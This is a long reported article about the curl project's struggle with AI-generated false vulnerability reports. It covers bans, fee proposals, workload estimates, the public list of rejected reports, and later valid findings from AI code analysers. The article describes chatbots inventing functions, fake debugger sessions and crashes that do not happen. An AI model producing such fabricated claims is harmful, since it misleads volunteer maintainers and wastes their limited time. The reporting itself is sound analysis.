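Commenters on the LinkedIn post suggested several alternatives. Tobias Heldt, who co-founded a security company, proposed a refundable deposit, much as readers of the January 2024 post had. Stenberg replied that this could work, perhaps with companies like HackerOne taking the lead. By July he had doubts, because a fee seemed hostile to him and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect it.

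Jim Clover, who runs an IT company, had given evilginx's report to ChatGPT, using OpenAI's o3 model. It correctly identified the report as technically unsound and found that it cited functions that don't exist. Clover asked whether curl could screen its reports this way. One success with a report already known to be false is little evidence of how many real vulnerabilities such a filter would throw out, and Stenberg's FOSDEM slides mention AI analysers that dismiss valid reports. Larson had objected in March that fighting AI text with AI means more use of generative AI, which rewards the companies that sell it. HackerOne later adopted AI screening, and Lee wrote in November 2026 that its AI agents were processing close to half of all reports, the clear-cut ones, at least as accurately as human analysts.

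Another commenter wanted to replace crowdsourced bounties with full-time security staff. Stenberg disagreed, and in May 2025 he was still defending the bounty as a bargain. It had paid 86,000 dollars for 78 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about 1,100 dollars each, and he said no professional would come close to that. That sum excludes the team's own hours, including time spent on reports that earned nothing.

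### What the question and the bans achieved

Stenberg said at FOSDEM that the question about AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting they had used AI. Damian Mulligan, a software developer, had commented on the LinkedIn post that people who want to abuse the system will do so with or without a checkbox.

The way Stenberg introduced the question probably discouraged honest answers. He had announced that anyone who answered yes would get a stream of hostile-sounding questions. A no had no consequences unless the team saw through it, so even a careful reporter with a real finding had a reason to hide their use of AI. The team could therefore learn little from the answers about who had used AI, and a no could even make a generated report seem more credible.

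Bans failed because a banned user could open a new account the next day, and by July Stenberg was calling them "a rather toothless threat". Newcomers also had no reputation on HackerOne to lose, unlike people who had spent years building one. In August he thought bans might work slightly better on GitHub, which hosts curl's code, because people tend to keep their accounts there for longer, but he wasn't sure.

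There is no sign that the measures reduced the number of slop reports, though the evidence is rough. By 14 July, the list of slop reports had six entries numbered higher than evilginx's report, which makes six in ten weeks. Stenberg had counted six in the first eighteen weeks of the year. The list is a selection, so the true number was probably higher, and nobody knows how many reports would have come without the bans. The publicity may even have brought some in.

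Both measures relied on people knowing they were doing something wrong. According to Stenberg, many reporters seemed to think they were helping, because AI marketing had misled them about what the tools could do. Someone who believed a chatbot had found a critical flaw in curl had no reason to think a rule against made-up reports applied to them.

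## July 2025: the post that questioned the bounty

On 14 July 2025, ten weeks after announcing the bans, Stenberg asked in a post titled *Death by a thousand slops* whether curl should stop paying for vulnerabilities. He wrote that the AI slop was not slowing down and that more "human slop" was arriving too. The team had received about two reports a week so far in 2025. About 20% of the reports were AI slop, and by early July only about 5% of all reports had turned out to be vulnerabilities.

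The name "human slop" is slightly misleading, because Stenberg used it for bad reports that the team couldn't immediately recognise as AI-generated but often suspected were. If a sender reworded a chatbot's answer well enough, the report would count as human slop.

### Why a successful programme was in doubt

Stenberg had considered the bounty a success until then. It had paid a little over 90,000 dollars for 81 confirmed vulnerabilities, all of them fixed. The total had been 78 in May, when he defended the bounty as a bargain, and the average payment was still about 1,100 dollars per vulnerability.

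But the Internet Bug Bounty, not curl, had funded the rewards since 2021. The programme's main burden on curl was the team's time, and that burden had grown. In the years to January 2024 the team read six or seven reports for every vulnerability it confirmed, but it had to read twenty once the confirmed rate fell to 5%.

Stenberg did not want to rush, so the bounty would continue while the team spent the rest of the year evaluating it, "for the sanity of the curl security team members". He was already sure that the project had to make bad reports much less tempting to send, whether or not AI was involved.

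### Hours per report

The post also gives Stenberg's most detailed estimate of the time a report takes. Each one occupies three or four of the seven team members, perhaps for 30 minutes each and sometimes for "up to an hour or three".

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 4 |
| Time for each person | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
| One report | 1.5 person-hours | 12 person-hours |
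| Eight reports | 12 person-hours | 96 person-hours |

His wording suggests that most reports are near the low end. Eight reports would then take 12 to 16 hours, and they would take 96 only if each took as long as the worst. These figures are also guesses, since the team does not record its hours.

Even the low figure is a lot for people who work on curl in their spare time. Stenberg wrote that losing three hours still left him time for other things, but that his colleagues might have only three hours a week for curl. If three or four of the seven team members look at each report, the average member sees about half of them. In a week with eight reports, that member would spend two hours on four reports, at half an hour each, and have one hour left for other work on curl. A single difficult report could use up all three hours. Besides the lost time, Stenberg mentioned the emotional toll of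 dealing with "mind-numbing stupidities".

The team chooses to spend some of this time. Stenberg encourages the others to back him up so that they treat each report correctly, although one person working alone would use fewer hours in total. A commenter under Stenberg's post told him that he was far too polite, that he should stop reading at the first sign of ChatGPT, and that the team was spending hours on these reports by choice.

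If the team followed that advice, it might dismiss a real problem. Another commenter had once reported that a maliciously compressed file could overload an open-source office program, and was scolded for it. The developers quietly fixed the problem almost a decade later, and the commenter now rarely reports anything.

Serious claims can take a lot of work to check, as did a report that reached curl at the beginning of August. It concerned a fault that appeared reliably only when curl ran several hundred transfers at once. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2025* described spending several hours tracking it down. The cause was a mistake in the tree structure that curl uses to sort its transfers by which will time out first. He then had to work out whether an attacker could trigger the fault, and what would happen if one did. After a few more days of discussion, the team decided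 that it was not a vulnerability, though the report led to two bug fixes. The report was a good one, and it probably took longer to handle than most of the slop.

### "Times eight the last week alone"

After describing the hours and the emotional toll, Stenberg added, "Times eight the last week alone." He seems to mean that the team had received eight reports in the past week and had gone through all of this for each one. Eight reports would be four times the average of two a week.

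His weekly email from the Friday before supports this. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] July 11, 2025*, counted six reports that week. The team closed all six as not applicable and marked one as AI slop. Two more over the weekend would make eight by Monday. At least one probably arrived, because his list of slop reports grew from twenty entries on Friday night to twenty-one in Monday's post, and the new entry has a higher HackerOne number than any report he linked to on Friday.

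*curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026), a post on the blog of the software company Pinggy, turns the sentence into a claim about the number of reports. According to the post, curl averages around two reports a week, "with spam spikes hitting eight times that in a single week". That would be sixteen reports, ten of them between Friday night and Monday. Both numbers come from Stenberg's post, but he gave them in different places, and his "eight" multiplied the burden of a report. He was also describing one week, not several spikes.

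The same blog post describes the early 2025 average of two reports a week as well above historical norms. It was above the rate of 2020 to 2022, when curl received a little over one a week. But it was not unusual for the bounty, since the 415 reports that Stenberg had counted by January 2024 average about 1.7 a week from when the bounty began.

The statistics give the same label, "not applicable", to two quite different reports among the six from that July week. One was titled "Arbitrary File Read via file:// Protocol in cURL". A web address that starts with `file://` is a request to read a local file, so the reporter had described a feature. Another reporter insisted that it was a security problem for curl to allow version 1.0 of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Stenberg did not agree that it was a security problem, but he thought it might be time for curl to require at least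 version 1.2 by default, and he began work on the change.

### Charging people to report

By July 2025 Stenberg had doubts about the refundable fee that readers kept suggesting. He still thought it would probably slow the senders down significantly, but he found it rather hostile for a project that wants to be open to everyone. Somebody would also have had to set up a way to collect and manage the money, which he called painful.

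Stenberg returned to the idea of charging a fee in January 2026, when he explained why curl was ending the bounty instead. Charging people in many countries is complicated, and somebody would have to maintain the system and deal with disputed payments, refunds and complaints. A fee would also keep some people out, including a few with real findings. He did not rule out a fee in the future.

Most of these objections are about administration, and the refund makes that problem worse. The team would still have to read every report to decide who gets money back, and then defend its verdict to anyone who lost money because of it. People already argued with the team about verdicts when only their reputation was at stake.

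The July post drew 58 comments, many proposing a fee of $1 to $25 for submitting a report. Several people wanted to refund the fee for any honest attempt, even a mistaken one. One suggested giving the fees from invalid reports to the next person who submitted a valid one. Another would charge only newcomers who wanted a reward, which best answers Stenberg's worry about openness because anyone else could still report for free.

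Whether a fee would deter people depends on what they expect to earn. LWN, a news site for open-source developers, reported that curl paid 500 dollars for a low-severity flaw and up to 10,000 for a critical one. With a 25-dollar fee, people who sent many reports would break even on the smallest reward if about one report in twenty was right, which was roughly the rate for all of curl's reports in early July. With a one-dollar fee, they would need only one in five hundred. A commenter warned that some senders would therefore treat the fee as a business expense. Another replied that slop never earns anything, so these people would lose money every time and eventually stop.

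The reply is right about people who track whether their reports earn money. It is less convincing about someone who sends a single report and sincerely believes it, because that person expects to get the fee back. They would learn from losing it only after the team had read the report. One commenter also saw a risk that people with real vulnerabilities would publish them or sell them on the black market rather than pay to report them.

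### Filters that do not involve money

Stenberg wanted HackerOne to offer "more tools and knobs to tweak". He admitted he wasn't sure exactly what the company should change, but made clear curl might leave if nothing happened. He had contacted HackerOne again and was waiting to see the result.

Because reputation scores did not deter people with new accounts, some readers wanted to require a good record before a reporter could earn a bounty. Newcomers with a real finding could ask an established researcher to vouch for them. This would remove much of the incentive to open new accounts, but it would also put reporters without connections at a disadvantage, such as a student who finds a flaw but may not know any security researchers.

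Several commenters liked the idea of asking newcomers for a short video that shows them reproducing the problem. This takes an honest reporter a few minutes, while someone who invented the flaw has nothing to film. People who had made a mistake in good faith would discover it while trying to record the video. A written demonstration is a weaker filter because it can be made up, as the crash in evilginx's May report was. Videos can be faked too, but in 2025 that took more effort than asking a chatbot for some debugger output. Faults like the one in August, which need hundreds of simultaneous transfers, would have been awkward to film, though people who report such faults have usually built a test already.

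Another reader suggested setting a trap by adding important-looking functions with obvious flaws to curl's source code but leaving them out of the finished program. The project could then automatically reject any report that named one. That might catch people who paste the source code into a chatbot, but it would not have caught the reports about functions that a chatbot had made up. Every honest developer who reads the code would also have to know about the decoys.

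### Ending the rewards

Near the top of his post, Stenberg asked whether to "drop the monetary reward". He thought this would make curl much less interesting to people who ask an AI random questions in the hope of earning something. The project would also lose some highly skilled professionals who look for vulnerabilities for a living, and he wondered whether it could, or must, accept that loss. He had introduced the bounty in 2019 partly to compete for these professionals' time.

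Stenberg doubted that removing the bounty would be enough, since reporters who believed they were helping might carry on without pay. On 12 August he wrote that he suspected removing the money "won't change things much".

However, a person can sincerely trust a chatbot's answer and still have asked the question only because curl paid for vulnerabilities. If money prompted the search, ending the rewards could reduce even the number of sincere false reports. By February 2026, Stenberg had moved towards money as the explanation. According to LWN, he told the audience at FOSDEM that the highest reward was a "pipe dream" for reporters. In April, after the payments had ended, he put the heading "No more AI slop" above his account of the new situation in *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026).

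### The count on 1 August

Stenberg went on holiday after the July post and published new figures when he returned. They appear in *[Daniel's week] August 1, 2025* (Stenberg, 2025). Subtracting Stenberg's figures of 9 May gives the numbers for the twelve weeks in between:

| Outcome | To 9 May | 9 May to 1 August | Total | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7% |
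| Ordinary bug | 10 | 8 | 18 | 26% |
| AI slop | 6 | 9 | 15 | 22% |
| Not applicable | 14 | 17 | 31 | 45% |
| Total | 32 | 37 | 69 | 100% |

Curl received about three reports a week in those twelve weeks, up from fewer than two a week before. Slop reports rose from one every three weeks to about one every nine days, despite the bans and the question about AI.

Still, slop made up only 15 of the 46 reports that revealed neither a bug nor a vulnerability. The team did not attribute the other 31 to AI. Some of them were presumably human slop in Stenberg's sense, which AI may have written, and others were honest mistakes. If AI had written all 46, its share of all reports would have been 67%, so the true share lies between 22% and 67%. In his slides for FOSDEM six months later, Stenberg estimated that slop made up 30 to 70% of submissions and noted that the exact rate was hard to assess.

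These are shares of reports, not of the time spent on them. Obvious slop may take minutes to handle and subtle slop an afternoon, and Stenberg described the summer's reports as ranging from "brainless entries" to complicated ones that took a lot of time. But if reports labelled as slop took about as long on average as other worthless reports, a perfect filter for recognisable slop would have saved the team only about a third of its wasted work.

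More surprisingly, the proportion of worthless reports had hardly changed since January 2024. At that point, 66% of all reports to the bounty had led to neither a vulnerability nor an ordinary bug, and in August 2025 the share was 67%. The categories may not match exactly, because the earlier count included an "informative" group that was mostly but not entirely ordinary bugs. The number of worthless reports did rise, from a little over one a week in the bounty's first years to a little over two a week between May and August 2025. Stenberg's complaint that they also took longer to reject is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from these counts.

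The proportion of reports that identified vulnerabilities had clearly fallen. Five of the 69 reports did so, compared with about ten expected at the old rate of 15%. At that rate, five or fewer would occur only about one time in 24, so chance was a weaker explanation than it had been in May. Slop didn't fully explain the fall either, because without the 15 slop reports the rate would still have been only 9%. More of the useful reports were now about ordinary bugs, which made up 26% of all reports, up from 19% in January 2024.

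### A plan for leaving HackerOne

In the email of 1 August, Stenberg wrote that the project would consider dropping the bounty later in the year unless the rate of slop went down. On 12 August, in *A future off HackerOne?* (Stenberg, 2025), he told curl's mailing list that he couldn't see any obvious improvements and that the project faced "a rather intense flood of rubbish". He proposed taking three steps in order, moving to the next only if the previous one hadn't helped enough.

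First, curl would leave HackerOne, perhaps in September, and take reports through GitHub's private reporting function, where Stenberg hoped bans would work a little better. He had asked the Internet Bug Bounty whether curl could move and keep its funding, but had not heard back. Next, the project would stop paying, at least temporarily, to see whether the money made any difference. If it didn't, as he suspected, the project could add some "friction" by requiring a contract or a deposit before it accepted a report.

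Stenberg was considering a deposit again a month after he had called a fee hostile, though only as a last resort. The order makes sense for a project that wants to remain open, since changing websites would exclude almost nobody and a deposit would exclude the most people. But it would also have meant trying the measure he expected to fail before the one he thought would probably slow people down. curl kept both HackerOne and the bounty until January 2026.

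### The keynote at FrOSCon

On 16 August, four days after sending the plan, Stenberg gave a keynote titled "AI slop attacks on the curl project" at FrOSCon, an open-source conference in Bonn. The organisers had placed it in a series of talks on the risks and side effects of AI. In his abstract, Stenberg attributed the problem to misplaced trust and did not mention money. He wrote that people ask AI bots to find security problems in open-source projects and get back "something that sounds right". He promised to show, with examples from curl, how the resulting reports waste everyone's time and how "totally beyond absurd" this is.

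The room had a few hundred seats. Stenberg wrote afterwards that all were taken, and that people filled the stairs and stood along the walls. He thought the questions proved that the subject felt current and "maybe even urgent".

He reported on the talk the next day in *[Daniel's week] August 17, 2025* (Stenberg, 2025), where he also shared news that complicated the talk's message. After more than thirty false alarms in a row, the team had received a report of a real, low-severity vulnerability, which he thought an AI had helped to find. The count of false alarms must include useful reports like the one that led to two bug fixes.

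## Autumn 2025: AI-assisted reports that were right

Big Sleep, a Google team that uses an AI agent to look for unknown vulnerabilities, reported the flaw that became CVE-2025-9086 to curl on 11 August. In *A new breed of analyzers*, Stenberg (2025) called it the first report to curl that seemed to have used AI to identify a security problem accurately. He didn't know how much of the work people had done, and wrote that the reporting process had "felt very human".

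Stenberg said in May that curl had never received a valid AI-assisted report, and this remained true for fourteen weeks. In September the project began to receive dozens of correct AI-assisted findings, most of them through one person.

### The list from Joshua Rogers

Joshua Rogers, an Australian security researcher with 15 years' experience, was comparing AI-based code scanners that his employer, a cryptocurrency company, might buy. He also tried them on open-source programs. He told the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen, for its article *AI slop?*, that he hesitated at first to report anything to curl. He could see the bugs in the code, but he feared the tiny chance that he was wrong and would end up in Stenberg's "hall of shame".

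His first security report, in mid-September, described a memory error in curl's code for FTP transfers that use Kerberos, a login system. The error was real, but another bug had stopped that code from working at all, so no attacker could reach it. Nobody had complained about the broken feature in about a year and a half. The project removed it and did not issue a CVE.

Rogers checked his next findings himself and submitted fixes through curl's public process. He told Bressers (2025), host of the podcast Open Source Security, that after about 15 reports Stenberg emailed to ask where they came from, because they concerned unrelated parts of curl that Stenberg hadn't touched in years. Rogers told him about the AI tools. Until then, the reports had apparently looked like any other competent work. Stenberg asked for all the results and offered to triage them himself.

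The list contained more than 200 possible problems, most of them from ZeroPath, an analyser sold by a start-up of the same name. In a Mastodon post in September, Stenberg praised the list as "actually truly awesome findings". He had already merged 22 fixes and had more than twice as many issues left to read. The post became news only around 2 October, when the forum Hacker News picked it up, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 3 October 2025. By then, 49 completed changes credited Rogers's data, as Willison reported in *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*.

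Most of the curl fixes corrected mixed-up variables, misread return codes, small memory leaks and similar mistakes. Stenberg thought the list might include one or two security flaws, and Elektroniktidningen noted that none of the 50 bugs was critical. The tools also relied on people to choose what to scan and decide which results were right. The curl fixes therefore don't support the magazine's claim that generative AI had now proven it could "independently discover new vulnerabilities".

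### How the analysers work

In *Hacking with AI SASTs*, Rogers explains how he thinks these products work. SAST stands for static application security testing, which examines source code without running it. He had no access to the products' internals, so parts of his account are inference.

People who ask a chatbot to find a vulnerability in curl usually give it nothing specific to examine. curl has almost 180,000 lines of code, and Rogers thinks this approach can't work on a program with hundreds of thousands of lines, because a language model, like a human reviewer, needs a place to start.

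An analyser first indexes the source code so that the model can look up any part later. Some products also try to establish what the program is for, because that affects what counts as a flaw. For example, many web applications shouldn't connect to any address a user supplies, but a proxy is meant to.

The analyser then collects candidate bugs. Some products run conventional scanners with very loose rules, which flag far too much code but miss less. ZeroPath also seems to ask the model about each function separately. For every candidate, the system looks up what the surrounding functions do and follows the data through them. A final stage is supposed to remove duplicates and discard any candidate that other code guards against, that no input can reach, or that the model made up.

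These steps address the faults in the earlier false reports. An analyser might well flag the `strcpy` that hackers_ reported in 2023, but following the data should lead it to the fixed 16 bytes and the length check. If the system looked up the function named in evilginx's HTTP/3 report, it would not find it.

The final stage makes many mistakes. ZeroPath misread macros, a kind of shorthand common in C code, and reported many duplicates. Rogers found the products' severity ratings so erratic that he ignored them. None of the scanners found an endless loop he knew of in a popular image-handling package, even when he wrote a rule that described such loops.

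Rogers has been enthusiastic about these products. He said nobody had paid him for the review, but that he would gladly accept payment to use such tools on open-source software. By mid-2026 he was working for one of the vendors, Aisle. His account of the curl bugs is easier to trust than his product rankings, because the fixes are in the project's own records.

### What the person does

Rogers scans the same code several times, because the tools report different bugs on each run. He then scans again with an added instruction to look for serious bugs of any kind, including places where the code doesn't do what its author seems to have intended.

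He has to work out which findings are real. When he doesn't understand one, he gives ChatGPT the description and the relevant code and asks whether the bug exists. He also asks it for searches he can run to find missing context, and sometimes for a script that triggers the fault. If he still can't tell whether an attacker could exploit a bug, he reports it as an ordinary bug and says he can't tell. He told Bressers he didn't think he had forwarded any of the AI-written patches unchanged.

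Many people who sent slop used the same kind of chatbot as Rogers, but they used it to come up with a claim and then to defend it when the team asked questions. Rogers used it to test a specific claim against the code.

Rogers stopped checking most of the curl findings after Stenberg asked for all of them. According to ZeroPath, Rogers opened 20 pull requests, or proposed changes, and the maintainers wrote about 130 more patches from the raw results. If those figures are right, most of the fixes came from findings that no human had checked before they reached curl.

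### Why other tools had missed these bugs

The project already used strict compiler warnings, several conventional analysers and fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of odd input to make it fail. The developers had fixed everything these methods reported, so Stenberg was surprised that a new tool found 200 more possible problems.

He thought one main reason was that conventional analysers need a finished build of the program. curl works with many optional libraries and operating systems, and nobody can build every combination. ZeroPath reads all the source code without building it, including parts that hardly any other analyser had examined.

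The new tools can also compare code with text in ordinary language. Rogers, in *Retrospective*, likens conventional analysers to spell-checkers and the AI ones to grammar-checkers, which use context to decide whether something is a mistake. One finding concerned SMTP, the protocol for sending email. An SMTP server uses a keyword to announce that it supports encryption, and the standard says the keyword can be in upper or lower case. curl treated the keyword as case-sensitive, so it might not encrypt the connection if a server sent it in lower case. The code was valid C, and only someone who knew the standard could see the mistake.

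In another case, a code comment described a function argument as optional, but leaving it out would have crashed the program. The project corrected the comment. Stenberg pointed out that such tools can also make mistakes by relying on an outdated comment.

### 809 issues and a yield of 15%

Stenberg and his colleague Stefan Eissing did most of the work on Rogers's first list. They finished it within a couple of days and believed that was everything. Rogers then sent 47 more issues, followed by another 158.

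Stanislav Fort of Aisle, a company with its own AI-based analysis system, was also searching curl's code. On 23 September 2025 he reported a real vulnerability, which the project published in November as CVE-2025-10966. He also sent two lists with about twenty possible issues between them. The combined total from ZeroPath and Aisle was over four hundred on 10 October. In his weekly email of 17 October, Stenberg announced that the team had worked through all 809 issues from the two companies, and had confirmed and fixed about 15%.

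The roughly 800 issues led to about 120 fixes. Soon afterwards, Rogers put the number at about 150 for ZeroPath alone, and the company has claimed about 170. The scans continued after the tally, which may explain the difference. The share of issues that led to fixes was falling, from about 50 of the first 200 or so to only about 70 of the other 600 or so. Stenberg wrote that the team had probably made most of the easy fixes and that returns were diminishing.

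Not all of the remaining 85% were false. According to Rogers, Stenberg put ZeroPath's false positives at about 20%. If that rate holds for the whole tally, nearly two thirds of the issues had some basis, but the team considered them too minor to fix or didn't quite agree with them. In March 2026 Stenberg ran an AI analyser on curl at its highest setting and judged the results perhaps 80 to 90% accurate, according to his weekly email of 20 March. That figure is the share of issues that were right, so it doesn't mean that the share leading to fixes had risen from 15%.

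The number also isn't comparable to the share of bounty reports that were right before AI, which was about 15%. That share counted confirmed vulnerabilities, while nearly all of the 120 fixes were for ordinary bugs.

### Why the team welcomed the list

If someone had sent 809 reports with the same yield through HackerOne, it would have paralysed the project. In July Stenberg had estimated that each report took the team at least one and a half person-hours, so 809 would take more than 1,200 hours, or about half a year of his working weeks. But if he and Eissing each spent two ten-hour days on the first list, they needed about twelve minutes per issue, including the time for any fixes.

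The team could work faster because nobody was claiming that each item was an emergency, expecting a reply within the hour or waiting for a reward. Stenberg had asked for the list and knew that a tool had written it. If an item looked trivial, he could drop it without arguing with anyone. The team kept the lists private in case they contained vulnerabilities, but didn't have to treat every entry as one.

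Having a full-time maintainer also helped curl. Bressers worried that somebody who spends an hour a week on a project would give up if 60 bugs arrived at once. Rogers had seen something similar a few years earlier, after he audited Squid, a widely used proxy, largely by hand and reported about 50 problems together. The developers were grateful but lacked the time and money to fix them, and it took two and a half years to work through them all, with his help.

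By then the curl project had its own access to ZeroPath, and Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 31 October 2025 that the team was "somewhat struggling with the flood" of possible problems. Another AI system, Artiphishell, had tried to reproduce some of them and succeeded with two. The team still had to judge whether those two were bugs, and it immediately dismissed one because curl was behaving as intended.

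In the same week, curl received six reports through HackerOne. The team marked three as AI slop and banned the senders, one of whom insisted that he had not used AI. Stenberg found it ironic that AI could now analyse code so well while curl kept getting "the worst kind of AI slop".

### Three vulnerabilities in December

In his weekly email of 13 December 2025, Stenberg wrote that two of that week's six reports were clearly slop and one was a real vulnerability. The team planned to publish that vulnerability and two others with the January release. People had found all three with AI-powered tools.

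The report dates show which three he meant. Fort had reported two of them:

- *CVE-2025-13034*, from 9 November, let curl skip a check on a server's identity. This could happen only over HTTP/3, with a particular encryption library, and if the user had switched off normal certificate checks.
- CVE-2025-14017, from 1 December, could disrupt the encryption settings when a program used several threads for LDAPS, a protocol for looking things up in directories.

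The project rated both as medium severity, and each earned 2,540 dollars. An anonymous HackerOne user reported the third, CVE-2025-14524, on 9 December. If a server redirected curl to a mail or directory server, curl might pass on a token that grants access to the user's account. OSV, a public vulnerability database, lists the flaw's severity as low and the reward as 505 dollars.

The third report suggests that AI can be useful to people who aren't known experts. An unknown reporter sent it through the same channel as the slop. If the team had accepted reports only from researchers it trusted, it might have missed this one.

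### AI reviewers for Stenberg's own code

By October Stenberg had tried GitHub's Copilot a little for reviewing proposed changes to curl and found it "mostly underwhelming". Two months later he was asking both Copilot and a competitor, Augment Code, to review his own pull requests, and he now considered both decent. They usually responded much faster than people. He preferred using both to choosing one because the two rarely made the same remarks.

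The AI reviewers' wrong remarks didn't bother Stenberg much, because he could ignore them as he does human reviewers' suggestions that he disagrees with. He wasn't paying for either AI service, and said that he would otherwise have had to weigh the benefit against the cost. In a later post, listed in *Tag Archives*, he wrote that AI reviewers can often still find an issue or two after human reviewers have no more objections.

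Stenberg was less interested in having AI write the code. In October he used no AI for development beyond small experiments, partly because the tools seemed to require an editor he disliked. According to Brockmeier, he said at FOSDEM in February 2026 that AI-written patches were never good.

### Did Stenberg change his mind?

Rogers thought that Stenberg had "seemingly come around" to the idea that AI could be useful, which is true of his opinion of the tools. Until that August he had known of no good example. By October he was writing about a new generation of analysers, although he called them an evolution rather than a revolution because curl routinely fixes several hundred bugs per release.

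His objection to slop hardly changed. He had complained about people who sent him claims they hadn't checked, and in August he was still arguing against a ban on AI. He then asked Rogers for hundreds of unchecked claims, which was consistent with his objection because this time he had agreed to do the checking and could stop whenever he liked.

In 2024 Stenberg had predicted that a tiny human check would greatly improve the results of AI tools. Rogers's tests suggest that the tool matters as much as the person. He found that ZeroPath detected practically every flaw in his test code, while two other products, Gecko and Amplify, detected almost none. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest in which AI systems searched software, including curl, with no human help. By December the curl team had gone through the results and found no real problem in curl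 among them. This is a weak test of AI working alone, because the contestants were looking for flaws that the organisers had planted.

Stenberg was wrong about how much checking the issues required. Confirming and fixing 15% of the 809 issues took weeks and required people who knew the code well enough to reject the rest.

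## The public list of false reports and the dispute over ridicule

While the team worked through the analysers' findings in private, Stenberg was adding to a public list of reports that had wasted its time. He keeps the list on GitHub under his username, bagder. Each entry gives the title and number of a HackerOne report, so anyone can look up the full exchange. The list had 21 entries when he reproduced it in July 2025, and 36 by 23 November. A reminder that curl instantly bans people who submit AI slop appears below the entries, along with a large "SLOP" sign.

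### What is on the list

The titles, together with what is known about a few of the reports, allow a rough sorting:

| Type of claim | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm over `strcpy` | 6 | "Buffer overflow in strcpy" |
| Other memory errors | 14 | "Double Free Vulnerability in libcurl Cookie Management" |
| Ordinary features or public files | 7 | "Public Exposure of Security Audit File" |
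| Everything else | 9 | "HTTP Request Smuggling Vulnerability Analysis" |

The `strcpy` reports include the WebSocket one from 2023. Two others have HackerOne numbers only nine apart and titles that begin "Use of Deprecated strcpy()", so one person probably sent both. One of them concerned code for debugging memory use. It would be rejected today even if the overflow were real, because curl's current policy excludes flaws that exist only in debug mode. Stenberg told subscribers in *[Daniel's week] January 2, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026) that he was removing `strcpy` from curl's source code altogether, which also removed the easiest target for AI-generated reports.

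The other memory errors sound plausible because C programs do have them. In a double free, for example, a program releases the same block of memory twice. But one of these reports was about a server that the curl project uses only for testing, and the policy warns that test code is not secure.

Reports about features may be accurate and still describe no flaw. One was about weak cryptography in libcurl. curl supports some outdated algorithms because certain protocols require them, and uses them only when the user asks for such a protocol or option. Another was about private keys in the source code, presumably the ones that curl's tests use. A third was about `file://` addresses, like the report that the team had rejected in July. A maintainer who knows what curl is for can probably dismiss these quickly, but the 20 reports about memory, more than half of the list, usually require somebody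 to read the code.

### Disproving a report piece by piece

In his October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) dissects a typical slop report under the heading "LIES". Like evilginx's HTTP/3 report of May 2025, it cites a function that doesn't exist, includes a fake debugger session with invented register contents, and claims a crash that doesn't happen.

The function is the easiest to check. A maintainer can search curl's current source code for its name in seconds, but also has to search the version named in the report, in this case 8.13.0, and the libraries that curl uses.

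Testing a reported crash means repeating the reporter's experiment. For the HTTP/3 report, that would have meant building curl with HTTP/3 support, installing the Python library aioquic, applying evilginx's patch to it and starting the malicious server. Purdy (2025) reports in *open source project curl is sick of users submitting ai slop vulnerabilities* that the patch did not apply, so the experiment could not be run as described. Even a run without a crash would not have ruled out the bug, because some memory errors crash a program on one machine and do nothing visible on another. When a test doesn't crash, the maintainer has to ask the reporter for more details.

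A debugger session lists the functions that were running when the program stopped, often with line numbers, and a maintainer can compare these with the source code. The session must be fake if it shows the program stopping in a function that no version contains, but a fake that names only real functions and plausible lines is hard to expose without trying to reproduce the crash.

The registers are even harder to check, because they hold whatever the processor was working on at one moment on one machine, and there is nothing to compare them with. The repeated letter A in evilginx's report is a standard pattern in tutorials on exploiting memory errors, so a chatbot could easily have picked it up there.

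The quickest method is therefore to check first whether the function ever existed. If it didn't, the debugger session and the registers must be fake too. A flaw can still be real even if the evidence for it is fake, so somebody has to consider whether the idea behind the report could work. In this case that took a maintainer who knew that HTTP/3 has no stream dependencies.

A working reproducer, a script that triggers the fault, would spare the team most of these steps. In a 2026 guide to good reports, Stenberg points out that a reporter who leaves it out passes the work on to the project. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) says that AI tools often produce good reproducers, and that this once complicated job now takes "a prompt or two".

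A few senders revealed that they had used a chatbot. One forgot to delete part of the prompt, "and make it sound alarming", according to Slashdot's *Curl Battles Wave of AI-Generated False Vulnerability Reports* (2025).

### Why curl publishes reports it has rejected

curl at first published only the discussions of real vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2021), in *SECURITY-PROCESS*, a change to the project's instructions that he wrote in December 2020, tells the team to have a HackerOne report disclosed once the vulnerability is public. The team later extended this to all reports, even the rubbish. Stenberg's announcement *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) says that the team had been disclosing every report for "the last year", which puts the change at around the time when slop began to increase.

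Stenberg's stated reason for publishing false reports is openness. Confirmed vulnerabilities get public advisories anyway, but outsiders can't judge whether the team was right to reject a report unless the project publishes it. His post *curl security moves again* (2026) lists the disclosure of all reports, "both correct and incorrect ones", among the features he wants in a reporting system. He also wants to mark each closed report as valid or invalid and to tag slop so that people can count and study it. GitHub, which curl used for security reports in February 2026, offered none of this for invalid reports. That was one of several reasons curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March.

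Publishing a report also exposes its sender, since anyone can see the username and every answer the person gave. Purdy notes that the team published the HTTP/3 report as an example. Stenberg also linked to some of the reports on Mastodon, where he made fun of them.

By January 2026 the project was warning in its security.txt, a file that websites use to tell people how to report flaws, that it would "ban you and ridicule you in public" for wasting its time on "crap reports". On 23 January the security researcher Peter Gutmann recommended curl's approach on oss-security, a mailing list about open-source security. Solar Designer (2026) then posted the whole file in *Vulnerability management and Open Source*.

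A warning in that file can reach people before they submit a report, while a ban comes only after the team has reviewed one. But the warning is broader than the project's stated policy. In its 26 January announcement, the project promised to ban and ridicule people who submit AI slop, whereas "crap reports" could include a beginner's honest mistake.

### "Ruined their professional life"

In mid-January 2026 Stenberg had a long discussion with someone he had mocked for an AI-generated report. The only account of it is his own, in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). The person insisted that Stenberg had "ruined their professional life" through his language and by linking to the report on Mastodon.

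Stenberg thought this was overdoing it. He didn't know the person's real name, language or sex, or even which continent they lived on. He knew only an alias they had once used in a report. He added that his subscribers could not tell which sender he meant because there had been so many silly reports.

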